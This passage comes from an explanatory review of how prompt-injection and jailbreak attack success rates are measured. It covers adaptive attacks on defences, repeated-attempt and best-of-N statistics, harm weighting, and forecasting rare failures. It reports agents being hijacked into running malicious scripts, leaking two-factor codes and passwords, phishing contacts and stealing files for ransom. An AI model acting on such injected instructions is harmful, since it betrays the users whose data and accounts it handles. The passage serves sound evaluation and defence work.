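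Moving the decision out of the agent doesn't help as much if another language model makes it. Zhang and colleagues tested DeAction, in which a second model checks each proposed action against the user's request. Adapting the attack to this defence raised its success rate from 60.9% to 88.3% against an agent that worked from screenshots alone.

### Are these attackers realistic?

A company could fairly object that nobody will attack its email agent with the resources of three AI laboratories and 500 contestants. When Nasr and colleagues attacked detectors, their search program also received the detector's confidence score for each attempt, which someone emailing a stranger's agent would not have.

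Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing only whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They say that users shouldn't think of a defence as secure in the way a good cipher is if a rented cluster of processors can defeat it in a day. This is a fair reply to a designer who says that a defence stops prompt injection, but the company can't learn from it how likely an attack is.

Once someone publishes a successful attack, others can copy it with almost no effort. Zhang and colleagues took attack web pages that had succeeded against one model and used them, without searching further, against agents running two other models behind the same defences. For browser agents, the average success rates were 84.1% and 94.7%, compared with 96.6% on the original model. Ma and colleagues have released a library of ready-made attacks with their benchmark so that designers can test against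 them.

Hofer and colleagues found, however, that attacks developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5. The attacker had to practise on GPT-5 itself, and even then succeeded only about 5% of the time. They also found that more capable models write more effective attacks, so a company can't assume that a success rate measured with last year's attacking model still applies to this year's attackers.

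The reply is therefore strongest for products that anyone can buy, because a copied attack will meet the same model and filter. It is weaker for an agent that a company has built for itself. The vendor of a product can block a published attack, but the attacker can run the loop again to look for another. *AutoDojo* also shows that some defences fail against attackers with very small budgets.

### Why adaptive rates rarely rank defences

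When the attacker searches separately for each goal, the adaptive rate is the share of goals for which the search found a working attack. A single working attack refutes the claim that the defence stops every allowed attack. Further successes show that the weakness is widespread, but the main conclusion about MetaSecAlign, that it doesn't stop an attacker who adapts, would be the same if the rate were 60% instead of 96%.

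Attack success rates of 71% against PIGuard and 96% against MetaSecAlign don't show that PIGuard is better, because both are lower bounds on how often the best possible attack would succeed. That attack might succeed 100% of the time against PIGuard and 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing their figures across defences, because they followed each original paper's tests and chose whichever attack seemed most promising. Adaptive attacks on PIGuard have had success rates of 71%, 28.0% and 4.6%, depending on who attacked it and which model it was protecting.

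A fairer comparison tests every defence with the same attacker, budget, model and tasks, as *AutoDojo* does. Even then, the attacker may suit some defences better than others. AutoDojo was at least as effective as four earlier adaptive attacks against every defence in that comparison except DRIFT, where one of the older attacks did better, so DRIFT looks safer under AutoDojo than it is. In some cases AutoDojo did worse than even the static attack, partly because its rules forbid reusing an existing attack unchanged. A real attacker has no such rule, so the better estimate for each defence is the highest success rate any allowed attack has achieved, static or adaptive.

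## From one attempt to many

An attacker who can't improve an attack may still be able to repeat it, and an email that an agent ignores the first time might work when sent again.

Let p be the probability that one attempt reaches a goal, and suppose that the attempts are independent and p never changes. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

k-try rate for one goal = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, an attacker with ten tries succeeds 9.6% of the time, and one with a hundred tries succeeds 63% of the time. In a test with n goals, whose probabilities p₁ to pₙ may differ, the k-try rate is the average over the goals:

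k-try rate = mean over i of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

Averaging the probabilities before applying the first formula gives too high an answer whenever they differ between goals, and the error can be very large.

### Two agents with the same one-try rate

Suppose attacks on two email agents both have a single-attempt success rate of 1%. Against the first agent, every attempt has a 1% chance of success, whatever the goal. Against the second, attempts at one goal in a hundred always succeed, and attempts at the other 99 always fail. After a hundred attempts at each goal, the attacker has achieved 63% of the goals against the first agent but only 1% against the second.

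If a law firm fears that a persistent rival wants to steal one particular contract, the firm should prefer the second agent. The rival would probably get the contract from the first agent within a hundred tries, but would get it from the second only if stealing that contract were the one goal in a hundred for which the attack always succeeds.

An attacker who would accept any of the hundred harms is a bigger threat to the vendor of the second agent than to the vendor of the first. Against the second agent, that attacker can try each goal once and is certain to find the one that works. The attack will then work on the first try against every customer until the vendor fixes the flaw. Against the first agent, the same hundred tries produce at least one success 63% of the time, and each further success takes another hundred tries on average. The second agent should be easier to repair, though,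 because it has one serious flaw instead of a small weakness on every goal.

These two agents are the extremes. If the average risk per try is 1%, the 100-try rate must lie between 1% and 63%, however the risk is spread over the goals. It can't fall below 1% because a hundred tries never do worse than one. The rate is highest, at 63%, when the risk is spread equally, because extra risk adds less to the 100-try rate on a goal that is already easy than on a hard one.

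The same reasoning limits what readers can infer from a published share of successful attempts. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's 3.77% for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol is a share of attempts, not the probability of a breach in real use. With ten independent tries per goal, the share of goals reached at least once could be anywhere from 3.77% to 32%. Anthropic reported 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with its new safeguards in a browser test that gave an attacker 100 attempts in each environment. That figure is the share of the attacks the model encountered that succeeded, not the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded. If the attacks were spread evenly over the environments, the share of environments could be as high as 76%.

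### Rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Some developers publish k-try rates. Anthropic's November 2025 announcement of Opus 4.5 included a chart of attack success rates at three attempt counts, which Willison (2025) transcribed in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The last two columns of the table below show the rates the formula would give if every goal had the same p.

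| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 10, if equal | 100, if equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 38% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% | 53% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 58% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% | 74% | over 99.9% |

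The Opus figures come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports. According to Anthropic's system card, this is the tool-use benchmark that came out of Gray Swan's earlier competition. VentureBeat lists the figures as results for coding, but the coding test was separate. In that test, attacks on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time at one attempt and 10.0% at 200.

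For every model in the table, the attack success rate at 100 attempts is lower than it would be if every goal were equally at risk, so the risk must vary between goals. A simple pattern fits the Opus 4.5 rates almost perfectly. If attacks never worked on 37% of the goals and each attempt worked 7.5% of the time on the rest, the formula would give 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0% at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. But we can't tell from the three published rates whether any goal is truly out of reach. If each attempt on the hard 37% had a one in 10,000 chance of working, the rates up to 100 attempts would look practically the same, and an attacker with 10,000 tries would reach most of those goals too. CAISI saw a similarly slow climb in its agent tests, from 57% to 80% over 25 tries.

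The number of attempts also affects how far apart the models seem. Haiku and Sonnet are one percentage point apart at one attempt and thirteen apart at a hundred. VentureBeat writes that Opus 4.5's advantage "compounds over repeated attempts". Over the same range, Opus 4.5's lead over Gemini grows from 8 percentage points to 29, but the ratio of Gemini's attack success rate to Opus 4.5's falls from 2.7 to 1.5.

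### Newer system cards

Later system cards also report success rates at several attempt counts, but they use different tests. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from its February 2026 card. When the model operated a computer through its screen, using extended thinking and no extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time at one attempt and 78.6% at 200. Safeguards lowered the rate at 200 attempts to 57.1%. In coding, none of 200 attempts worked. For Opus 4.5, the attack success rate on computer use with extended thinking had been 0% even at 200 attempts. Anthropic then said it would develop stronger attacks, so the increase may be due to a better attacker rather than a weaker model.

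By July 2026 Anthropic had dropped the Gray Swan benchmark it used for Opus 4.5, because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. The replacement has 1,130 attacks and reports success rates for up to 15 attempts. Between one attempt and 15, the rate rose from 0.5% to 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 3.1% to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates at 15 attempts would have been about 7% and 38%. Opus 5's rate at 15 attempts was 2.0%, lower than Sol's at one. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but tested the others through their public services, which may have had additional safeguards.

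The same card has a case that almost exactly matches the second email agent. In the computer-use test of Opus 5 with extended thinking, an attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. All of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time. If the risk had been equal across scenarios, about nine of them would have had at least one success.

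The browser test included ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards and with extended thinking, about 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and about 12 against Claude Sonnet 5. The successes against Opus 5 fell in 11 scenarios, and those against Sonnet 5 fell in 9. The two models are therefore about equally vulnerable by the number of scenarios broken within ten attempts. But a single attempt was about four times as likely to succeed against Opus 5, so Sonnet 5 is much the better choice when users face the attack only once.

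With so few scenarios, small differences in k-try rates mean little. In the computer-use test for Sonnet 4.5, safeguards lowered the one-attempt rate from 14.2% to 9.1% but seemed to raise the 200-attempt rate from 85.7% to 92.9%. If that test also had 14 scenarios, as the percentages suggest, the rise reflects one more scenario in which an attack succeeded.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports. A buyer should check whether that holds for both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios with at least one success, since the two can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added its injection detectors to Claude Mythos 5 in the July coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with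 at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40.

### One response against 392

A method can look better than its rivals just because its designers gave it more tries. The clearest example Chouldechova and colleagues found is from Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for their jailbreak and 31% for an older method, GCG.

Huang and colleagues' method keeps the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They took eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked one for the judge to assess. GCG instead searches for 500 steps for a string of characters to add to the request, and it got one response, to the request with the final string added.

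If each try has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response, at least one of 392 tries will succeed 98% of the time. The new method could therefore have reached 89% without being any more effective per try. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude only that the comparison doesn't show which method is better. They suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, by testing that many of the 500 strings it produced along the way.

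They also reran the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, with 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting. The one-try rate stayed at around 20% for nearly all the settings, but the 49-try rate rose with the temperature. At low temperatures a model gives almost the same response every time, so a request tends to work every time or never, as with the second email agent. Raising the temperature made many of the successful requests less reliable and gave many of those that had always failed a small chance of working, so the average hardly changed but an attacker with 49 tries could reach more goals.

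Repetition alone is a strong attack by this measure. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu and colleagues' 160 test prompts to Llama 2 7B unaltered, fifty times each at a high temperature. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues had tested on this model scored 88%, also with about fifty tries, and most of the others scored below 60%.

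The 83% is a poor estimate of how dangerous the model is, because some of these prompts break no policy and the judge's false positives add up over fifty responses. It is more useful as a baseline, because the jailbreaks were tested on the same prompts with about as many tries, although the judge was not identical. A designer who claims a jailbreak works should show that it beats asking the plain question the same number of times.

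### The power law in best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N jailbreaking turns repetition into a method by sending N slightly altered copies of a request and counting a success if any of them works. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that its success rate rose in a regular way across many models, for text and for other kinds of input:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. When the ASR is close to 100%, the left side is almost equal to the share of goals that the attacker hasn't reached. This relation is called a power law. With b = 0.5, for example, a hundredfold increase in N cuts the left side to a tenth. The researchers used the fit to forecast the success rate from a tenth of the samples.

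The pattern is odd because the k-try formula predicts a much faster drop in the failure rate for any single goal. With a p of 5%, the chance that every try fails is 0.6% after 100 tries and 0.0035% after 200. This drop is exponential, and each extra hundred tries divides the remaining chance by about 170.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains how the slow curve comes from averaging many fast ones. After k tries, the attacker has almost certainly reached the goals whose p is far above 1/k, and has mostly failed at those whose p is far below it. The share still unreached is therefore roughly the share of goals with a p below 1/k. Suppose that for small x, the share of goals with a p below x is proportional to x^b. Then

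share unreached after k tries ≈ constant × (1/k)^b = constant × k^(−b)

which is the power law. If b = 0.5 and exactly √x of the goals have a p below x, about 8.8% of goals are unreached after 100 tries and 0.89% after 10,000. The first tries use up the easy goals, and the later ones go to goals that are harder and harder.

The explanation requires a "heavy left tail", meaning that many goals have a tiny but nonzero p. In the jailbreaking data, failures on each request fell exponentially, and the distribution of p had such a tail for the models that followed a power law. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no such tail, and its average didn't follow a power law. That exception is good evidence for the explanation, which would be less informative if it fitted every model regardless of its tail.

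Two papers from 2026 dispute how well the law holds. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) used a standard method to extrapolate its results beyond 100 tries. The method assumes that p follows a Beta distribution across goals, but the data didn't fit. Attacks succeeded on nearly every try for some goals, rarely for others, and never for a large share, so the paper had to add a group of goals with a p of exactly zero. If such a group exists, the success rate levels off below 100% no matter how many tries the attacker makes, and a power law fitted to the early tries will eventually overestimate it. However, a goal with a p of 1% has a 37% chance of seeing no success in 100 tries, so some of the goals in that group may be difficult rather than impossible.

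*Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that the success rate doesn't follow a clean power law. It also questions an earlier finding that the curve becomes exponential when N is very large, a result that could be due to the limited number of requests in the test. Any finite list has a hardest request, with some chance p of success per try. Once the attacker has made far more than 1/p tries at it, no harder requests remain to slow the curve, so it falls exponentially, as it would for a single request. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* had reported hints of faster progress than the power law for GPT-4o, and noted that fewer false positives from its classifier would give a more accurate picture.

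The forecast gives a tester an easy way to decide whether a longer test is worth running. It can't replace that test, because the result at 10,000 tries depends on the goals with a p of around one in 10,000, and a test that stopped at 100 tries gives almost no information about them.

### When attackers can try again

Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can usually retry quickly. Anthropic reports that testers from Trajectory Labs sent its model Claude Fable 5.1 over 6,500 requests in roughly 74 hours. At that rate, a hundred attempts take just over an hour. If a model's weights are public, an attacker can run it privately, where the developer can't count or stop the attempts.

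An attacker using prompt injection gets fewer chances at any one victim. A stranger who emails the same employee a hundred times will attract attention. The attacker may also have to wait until the employee gives the agent a task that involves reading the message.

An attacker can also spread attempts across many targets. VentureBeat contrasts a phishing campaign, which hits millions of users once each, with a state that runs thousands of variations against one target, and it applies the single-attempt success rate to the campaign. That rate correctly describes the risk to each recipient, but the criminal running the campaign still gets many attempts. If the single-attempt rate p is 0.2%, emails to 10,000 agents will produce about twenty successes, and a criminal who needs only one is almost certain to get it.

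A rate limit, which caps the number of requests in a given period, doesn't change the k-try rate. At ten attempts a day, a hundred attempts take ten days but are just as likely to produce at least one success. The delay helps only if the defender uses it, for example to notice the attack or install a fix, or if the attacker's goal has a deadline.

Detection does change the odds, because it can end the series before the attack works. Suppose that the defender notices each failed attempt with probability c and then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

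p / [p + (1 − p) × c]

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the defender never notices failures, an attacker who keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually. If the defender notices 5% of failures, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being noticed is 17%, and if the defender notices 20%, it is about 5%. A monitor that misses four out of five failed attacks can still be very useful against an attacker who needs many tries.

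Account bans have this effect only if the attacker can't easily come back. With five accounts that the defender has to catch separately, the 17% rises to about 60%. A ban works better when the defender can link the accounts or block the attack's wording for everyone after catching it once.

None of this protects the second email agent from an attacker who already knows its weak goal, because that attack works on the first try and leaves no failures to notice. The attacker may have found the weakness by practising on a private copy of the same product, where the victim company could not see the failed attempts.

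## Rare and severe failures behind an average

An attack success rate counts every success once, however much harm it does. If one planted email gets an agent to send a stranger a friendly greeting and another gets it to send out a company's files, each adds one to the numerator. Someone deciding what an agent may do needs to know what harm the successful attacks did and whether the test was large enough to reveal rare, severe failures.

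### Five tasks with an average of 57%

CAISI published its agent-hijacking tests in January 2025. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking on the AgentDojo test suite. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in the suite and adding tests for three harms it didn't cover: running a program from an untrusted web address, stealing data in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails. They frequently got the agent to do all three.

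They then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace and testing them on held-out tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the simulated banking, travel and messaging accounts, although the team hadn't designed them for those.

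CAISI next looked at five of the things an attacker might make the agent do:

- send a harmless email to a stranger
- download and run a malicious script
- send a stranger the user's two-factor authentication code
- send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is meeting that day
- email the five largest files in the user's cloud drive to a stranger, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand

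The average success rate was 57%, but the rates for individual tasks ranged from far below that to well above it. The malicious script had a high success rate, and its consequences are severe because an attacker who can run code on a computer can launch many other attacks from it. File theft succeeded less often, but CAISI argues that it is serious enough to need a defence. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80% and the rates for individual tasks changed considerably.

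Each task counts for a fifth of this average, so a developer who stopped only the harmless email could lower it by up to 20 percentage points without preventing any serious harm.

The averages from the 2026 Gray Swan competition hid similar differences. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but Dziemian and colleagues report that participants got it to carry out 13 of the 37 harmful actions at least once. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.5% of the time overall but 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through its screen, so a company that wants an agent for that kind of work should use the higher figure.

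### Weighting successes by harm

One remedy is to multiply each harm's success rate r by its cost c and add up the results:

expected loss = r₁ × c₁ + r₂ × c₂ + …

Here is an invented example with two agents and two harms, in which an attacker makes one attempt at each:

| | Harmless email (costs $10) | Stolen files and ransom (costs $1,000,000) | Average success rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
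| Agent A | 90% | 1% | 45.5% | $10,009 |
| Agent B | 40% | 10% | 25% | $100,004 |

Agent B has the lower attack success rate but ten times the expected loss. Nearly all of the loss comes from the ransom attack, so the comparison depends on whether that attack succeeds only 1% of the time against Agent A. At that rate, a tester who made 100 attempts would have a 37% chance of seeing no successes.

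The harm from a failure is also uncertain and differs between customers. Some benchmarks rate severity on a scale instead. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), a benchmark of jailbreaks that use images as well as text, rates harm from 1 to 10, where 10 is an act that could threaten humanity's existence. It is meant to find "High-Impact, Low-Frequency" events that overall rates hide. Such scores are useful for sorting failures but unsuitable as weights, because a harm rated 10 may be millions of times worse than one rated 1. The benchmark's success rate counts each qualifying response once, however severe the harm.

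A simpler approach is to publish a separate rate for each kind of harm, as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) does. Without a jailbreak, models gave unsafe responses to 1.56% of prompts about violent crimes and 20.31% of prompts about sexual content. With jailbreaks, the rate for violent crimes rose to about 16.7%, nearly eleven times as high, while the rate for sexual content fell slightly, to 17.67%. The two largest rises were for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, two of the gravest subjects, and a combined rate would not have shown this.

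Nguyen and colleagues also want testers to report separate figures for how fully the model complied, how severe the harm would be, what resources the attack required and how much the result depends on the settings, because a single score can obscure each of these. With separate figures, a hospital and a games company can also weigh the same test results by how much each kind of failure would matter to them.

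### Two models with similar averages

Two models can have nearly the same average attack success rate but very different weaknesses. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built a benchmark of 21 scenarios, each with a job for the model and a result that counts as a failure. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as attacker and as defender, in every combination. Each combination ran five times per scenario, for a total of 945 trials. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read the defender's earlier replies, while the defender had no memory of earlier rounds. The models had no working tools, so a successful attack produced a forbidden answer but no real theft or payment.

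In the first round, attacks succeeded in 0% to 1% of trials, depending on the defender. Over 15 rounds, the rates were 8.3% to 19.0%, according to Jain and colleagues' ICML conference abstract. Their full paper, which seems to score the same trials by slightly different rules, reports 7.9% to 16.8%. The rates were still rising when the trials ended.

Opus and GPT-5.4 had similar averages, 8.3% and 11.1% according to the abstract, and the difference could be due to chance. But in one scenario, where a coding assistant's input contained an earlier user's password, Opus leaked the password in 9 of 15 trials (60%) and GPT-5.4 in 1 of 15 (7%). In one of those nine trials, Opus refused to share another user's credentials, then printed the password while explaining how to encode special characters.

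With 21 scenarios and so few trials in each, some large gaps will appear by luck, and this one had attracted attention because it was large. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the scenario twice with 60 trials per defender. Opus leaked the secret in 50% of trials in the first repeat and 63% in the second, compared with 10% and 23% for GPT-5.4. The gap persisted but was smaller than it had first seemed. Gemini had a different weakness when reviewing research papers, where it accepted forged review scores that an author had put in a rebuttal. That attack worked in 26 of 60 repeat trials against Gemini and in none against Opus.

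The averages also depend on some fairly harmless successes. In one scenario the model drafted replies to support tickets, and any reply containing the attacker's referral code counted as a failure, even a reply to the attacker's own ticket. This scenario supplied 30 of the 108 successes in the full paper. Without it, Opus and GPT-5.4 would each have had 17 successes in 300 trials. A broader check, which looked for protected text anywhere in the model's output, raised Opus from 25 successes to 48 and GPT-5.4 from 30 to 34, reversing their order. In some of the extra cases, the model only repeated text that the attacker had supplied.

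An average can also improve while a severe weakness stays the same. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to distrust later additions that contradicted the original material. The attack success rate across six scenarios fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. The forged review scores stopped working entirely, but the secret leaked in 18 of 45 trials both before and after the paragraph was added.

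### What zero failures can rule out

The most severe failures may be too rare to appear in a test at all. If each of n independent attacks has the same probability p of success, the chance that none succeeds is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest p they can't rule out is therefore the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

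Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 attacks all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. If an agent received 100,000 such attacks a year, about 300 could succeed. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need to run about three million attacks without a single success.

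Drug researchers use the rule when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says the rule has been in the medical literature since 1975 and warns that it can make a side effect look more common than it is. That happens when people treat 3/n as an estimate rather than an upper limit, since the true rate may be far lower.

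Another medical guide, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied. The same question applies to a red team's judge, which can miss successful attacks. If it detects only 60% of them, the limit rises from 3/n to 3/(0.6 × n), or 5/n.

Similar attacks raise the limit much further. Suppose the 1,000 attacks are variations on ten templates, and all variations on a template succeed or fail together. The tester has effectively run only ten trials, and the exact formula gives a limit of 26% instead of 0.3%.

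The upper limit on the success rate is also higher for any single harm than for the whole test. If the tester divides 1,000 independent attacks equally among 50 goals and all 20 attacks on one goal fail, that rules out only success rates above about 14% for that goal. A tester who is mainly worried about the ransom attack would do better to make 200 attempts at it. If they all failed, the limit would fall to 1.5%.

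These limits do not apply to an attacker who chooses inputs differently from the tester, because the p in the formula is an average over the distribution that supplied the test attacks. Suppose an email always works but appears only once in ten million draws from that distribution. It adds only 0.00001 percentage points to p, and the test will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who discovers it can send only that email and succeed every time.

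An experiment by Jain and colleagues shows how far the limit can be from the truth. In three of their scenarios, attackers who couldn't see earlier attempts or replies failed in all 36 trials, with 15 attempts per trial. The rule of three gives a limit of about 8%, but attackers who could see the history succeeded in 13 of 36 trials, or 36%, with the same number of attempts. Deep and colleagues reported zero leaks in 15,000 attacks for output filters, which would suggest a limit of 0.02% per attack, but the rule doesn't apply to their adaptive attacker either.

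Even when a failure rate is based on many real failures, it can be useless for predicting the rate for another kind of attack. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three detectors of malicious prompts. They missed 14%, 1% and 8% of jailbreaks, but 69%, 69% and 97% of a set of hijacking attacks. They scored the attacks they missed as almost certainly harmless, so slightly lowering the threshold for flagging a prompt would have caught few of them.

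### Forecasting the riskiest query

The rule of three treats each test result only as a success or failure, although two refused queries can carry very different risks of a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these risks to predict failures that haven't happened yet.

They call the risk of a query x its elicitation probability, p(x). A few queries have much higher values than the rest, and most of the danger comes from them. A larger deployment will contain more extreme queries than the test did, and the forecast estimates how extreme they will be. It has five steps:

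1. Measure p(x) for every query in the test.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ(x) = −log(−log p(x)). The score rises with p(x), but it spreads out the very small probabilities so that they are easier to compare.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them, log P(ψ > t) ≈ a × t + b. Here P(ψ > t) is the share of queries that score above t, and a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
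4. Extend the line to a deployment of n queries. The score Q that one query in n exceeds satisfies −log n = a × Q + b, so Q = −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert Q back into a probability, exp(−exp(−Q)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods larger than any on record. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values of a random quantity follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which makes the line in step 3 approximately straight.

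For example, suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has one above 0.1%. Between these two points, −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of three quarters. If the line stays straight, every further tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. One query in 10,000 would then have a probability above 0.56%, one in 100,000 above 2.1% and one in a million above 5.4%. The test the developer used to make this estimate might not have produced any harmful responses.

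The same line can predict the share of queries whose risk exceeds a threshold. It can also predict the chance of at least one harmful response when the model answers every query once, which can be high even if no single query is very risky. This chance is given by the k-try formula, with a different query on each try.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of the 19, then used a small group of queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a large group. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

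Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, so the method is usually fairly accurate but sometimes very wrong. It still did better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. The bell curve's forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line, and forecasting too low is the more dangerous mistake.

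Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that without generating any responses. A model can give the same information in many other words, so this probability understates the risk. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a revealing keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would work more often than not.

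The line depends on only ten scores, so a few unusual queries can tilt it. Jones and colleagues did not extrapolate by more than a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much. They expect the method to work at that scale but haven't shown it.

### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

A tester who wants to use the forecast with real responses needs a way to measure small elicitation probabilities with less computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* first shows how many of these small probabilities a normal test misses. The researchers gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They began with one response per request, in which the model always chose the most probable next word, and then sampled 10,000 responses at random.

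| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one response each | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B look about equally safe in the first column and very different in the second. Some of the increase could come from judge errors, though. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as broken even if the model never failed. The low figure for Olmo shows that the judge's error rate on that model's responses was at most about one in 50,000, but it may have been higher for the other models.

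Sampling 10,000 responses to every request is expensive. The researchers' alternative is importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They make a second version of the model that is much more likely to give harmful answers, by adjusting its internal activity as it writes. They sample from this unsafe version and then correct for the fact that it misbehaves too often:

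estimated risk = mean over i of [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ) × h(xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is the i-th sampled response, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge considers it harmful and 0 otherwise. The real model writes that response with probability p(xᵢ), and the unsafe version writes it with probability q(xᵢ). Suppose half of the unsafe version's responses are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times as likely to come from the unsafe version as from the real model. Each harmful response then counts as 1/5,000, and the estimated risk is 0.5 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000.

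The researchers could estimate probabilities of about 0.01% with 500 samples. If the same number of samples were drawn from the real model, they would include no harmful response 95% of the time, and the rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.6%, which is 60 times the true risk. Overall, importance sampling needed a tenth to a twentieth as many responses as ordinary sampling to match its results.

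The unsafe version has to misbehave in the same ways as the real model. If it gives harmful answers that the real model would almost never write, each one adds almost nothing to the estimate, which then depends on a few unusual samples. To prevent this, the researchers tuned how strongly they altered the model and could switch to the real model after the first part of a response. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

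Ordinary rewording can change the risk so much that a precise estimate for one request may not help a developer predict the risk of the next. One of Grok-3's rewordings raised Phi-4's risk on a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes from roughly one in a million to 19%. The researchers therefore estimated the risk for 7,725 reworded requests and used 30% of them to predict which of the other 70% were riskiest. The predictions were good, but the random split probably put rewordings of the same request in both groups. Predicting the risk of requests on new subjects would be a harder test.

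### Models trained for accurate forecasts

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines why forecasts made by extending a line through the highest test scores go wrong. Part of the error is random noise, which training can't remove. The trend may also curve beyond the last test score. The worst error occurs when the deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test lacked. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model misbehave, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, and a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The line then reflects only the common prompts, so the forecast is too low.

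They found errors in this direction on real data. They took messages that the creators of a public collection of chatbot conversations had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small pretend test and a large pretend deployment. They make the forecast from the test, check it against the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the error.

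A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In an experiment where a small model had to keep a password secret, training without a safeguard against this reduced the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would reduce the error by raising an input's risk score. With this safeguard, training cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leak far less likely. In a simulated maze with rare traps, it cut the squared error by a factor of 14.

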